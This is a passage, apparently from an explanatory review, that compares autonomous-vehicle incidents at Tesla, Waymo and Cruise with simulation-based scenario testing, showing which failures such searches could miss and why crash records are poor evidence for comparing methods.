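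In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system Full Self-Driving after four crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. The causes of the poor visibility included sun glare, fog and airborne dust. Akinwande and colleagues' colour braking generator allows a search to vary the sun's altitude, which would cover part of this range of conditions, but glare also depends on the sun's direction relative to the camera. Many simulators offer fog, but testers could more easily overlook airborne dust.

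Other cases involve objects rather than light. In May 2025, Waymo recalled 1,212 robotaxis, through a software update, because they could hit chains, gates and similar barriers. A search over the positions of cars and pedestrians would never have placed a chain across the road, though a search that could add new types of object might have if someone had put chains on the list. A chain also covers very few pixels, so a learned code could omit it as easily as it could omit a distant pedestrian.

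Sometimes the missing item is outside the camera image. Waymo recalled 672 vehicles in June 2024 after one of them hit a utility pole in an alley in Phoenix. The company traced the crash to software that rated the pole as unlikely to cause much damage and to a map that lacked the edge of the road. A tester could have moved poles around a simulated street for a long time without finding this failure, unless they also varied the map.

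The safety requirement can also be too narrow. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her too, stopped, and then tried to pull over while she was underneath it. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles the following month. A search like Fremont and colleagues' varies when a pedestrian walks and hesitates, and scores each run by how close the car comes. Even if the search had included a pedestrian thrown by another car, it would have counted the first contact as the failure, with no need to examine what the car did next.

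These comparisons have the benefit of hindsight, because any condition is easy to name after a crash. Crash records also rarely show which input was responsible. A crash in fog may be due to the camera image, the car's speed, the driver's inattention or all three, and the pole recall is unusual in giving a specific cause. The records can't be used to compare testing methods either, because they contain only failures that reached the road, not those that a company's tests caught earlier, and they seldom show which conditions those tests varied.
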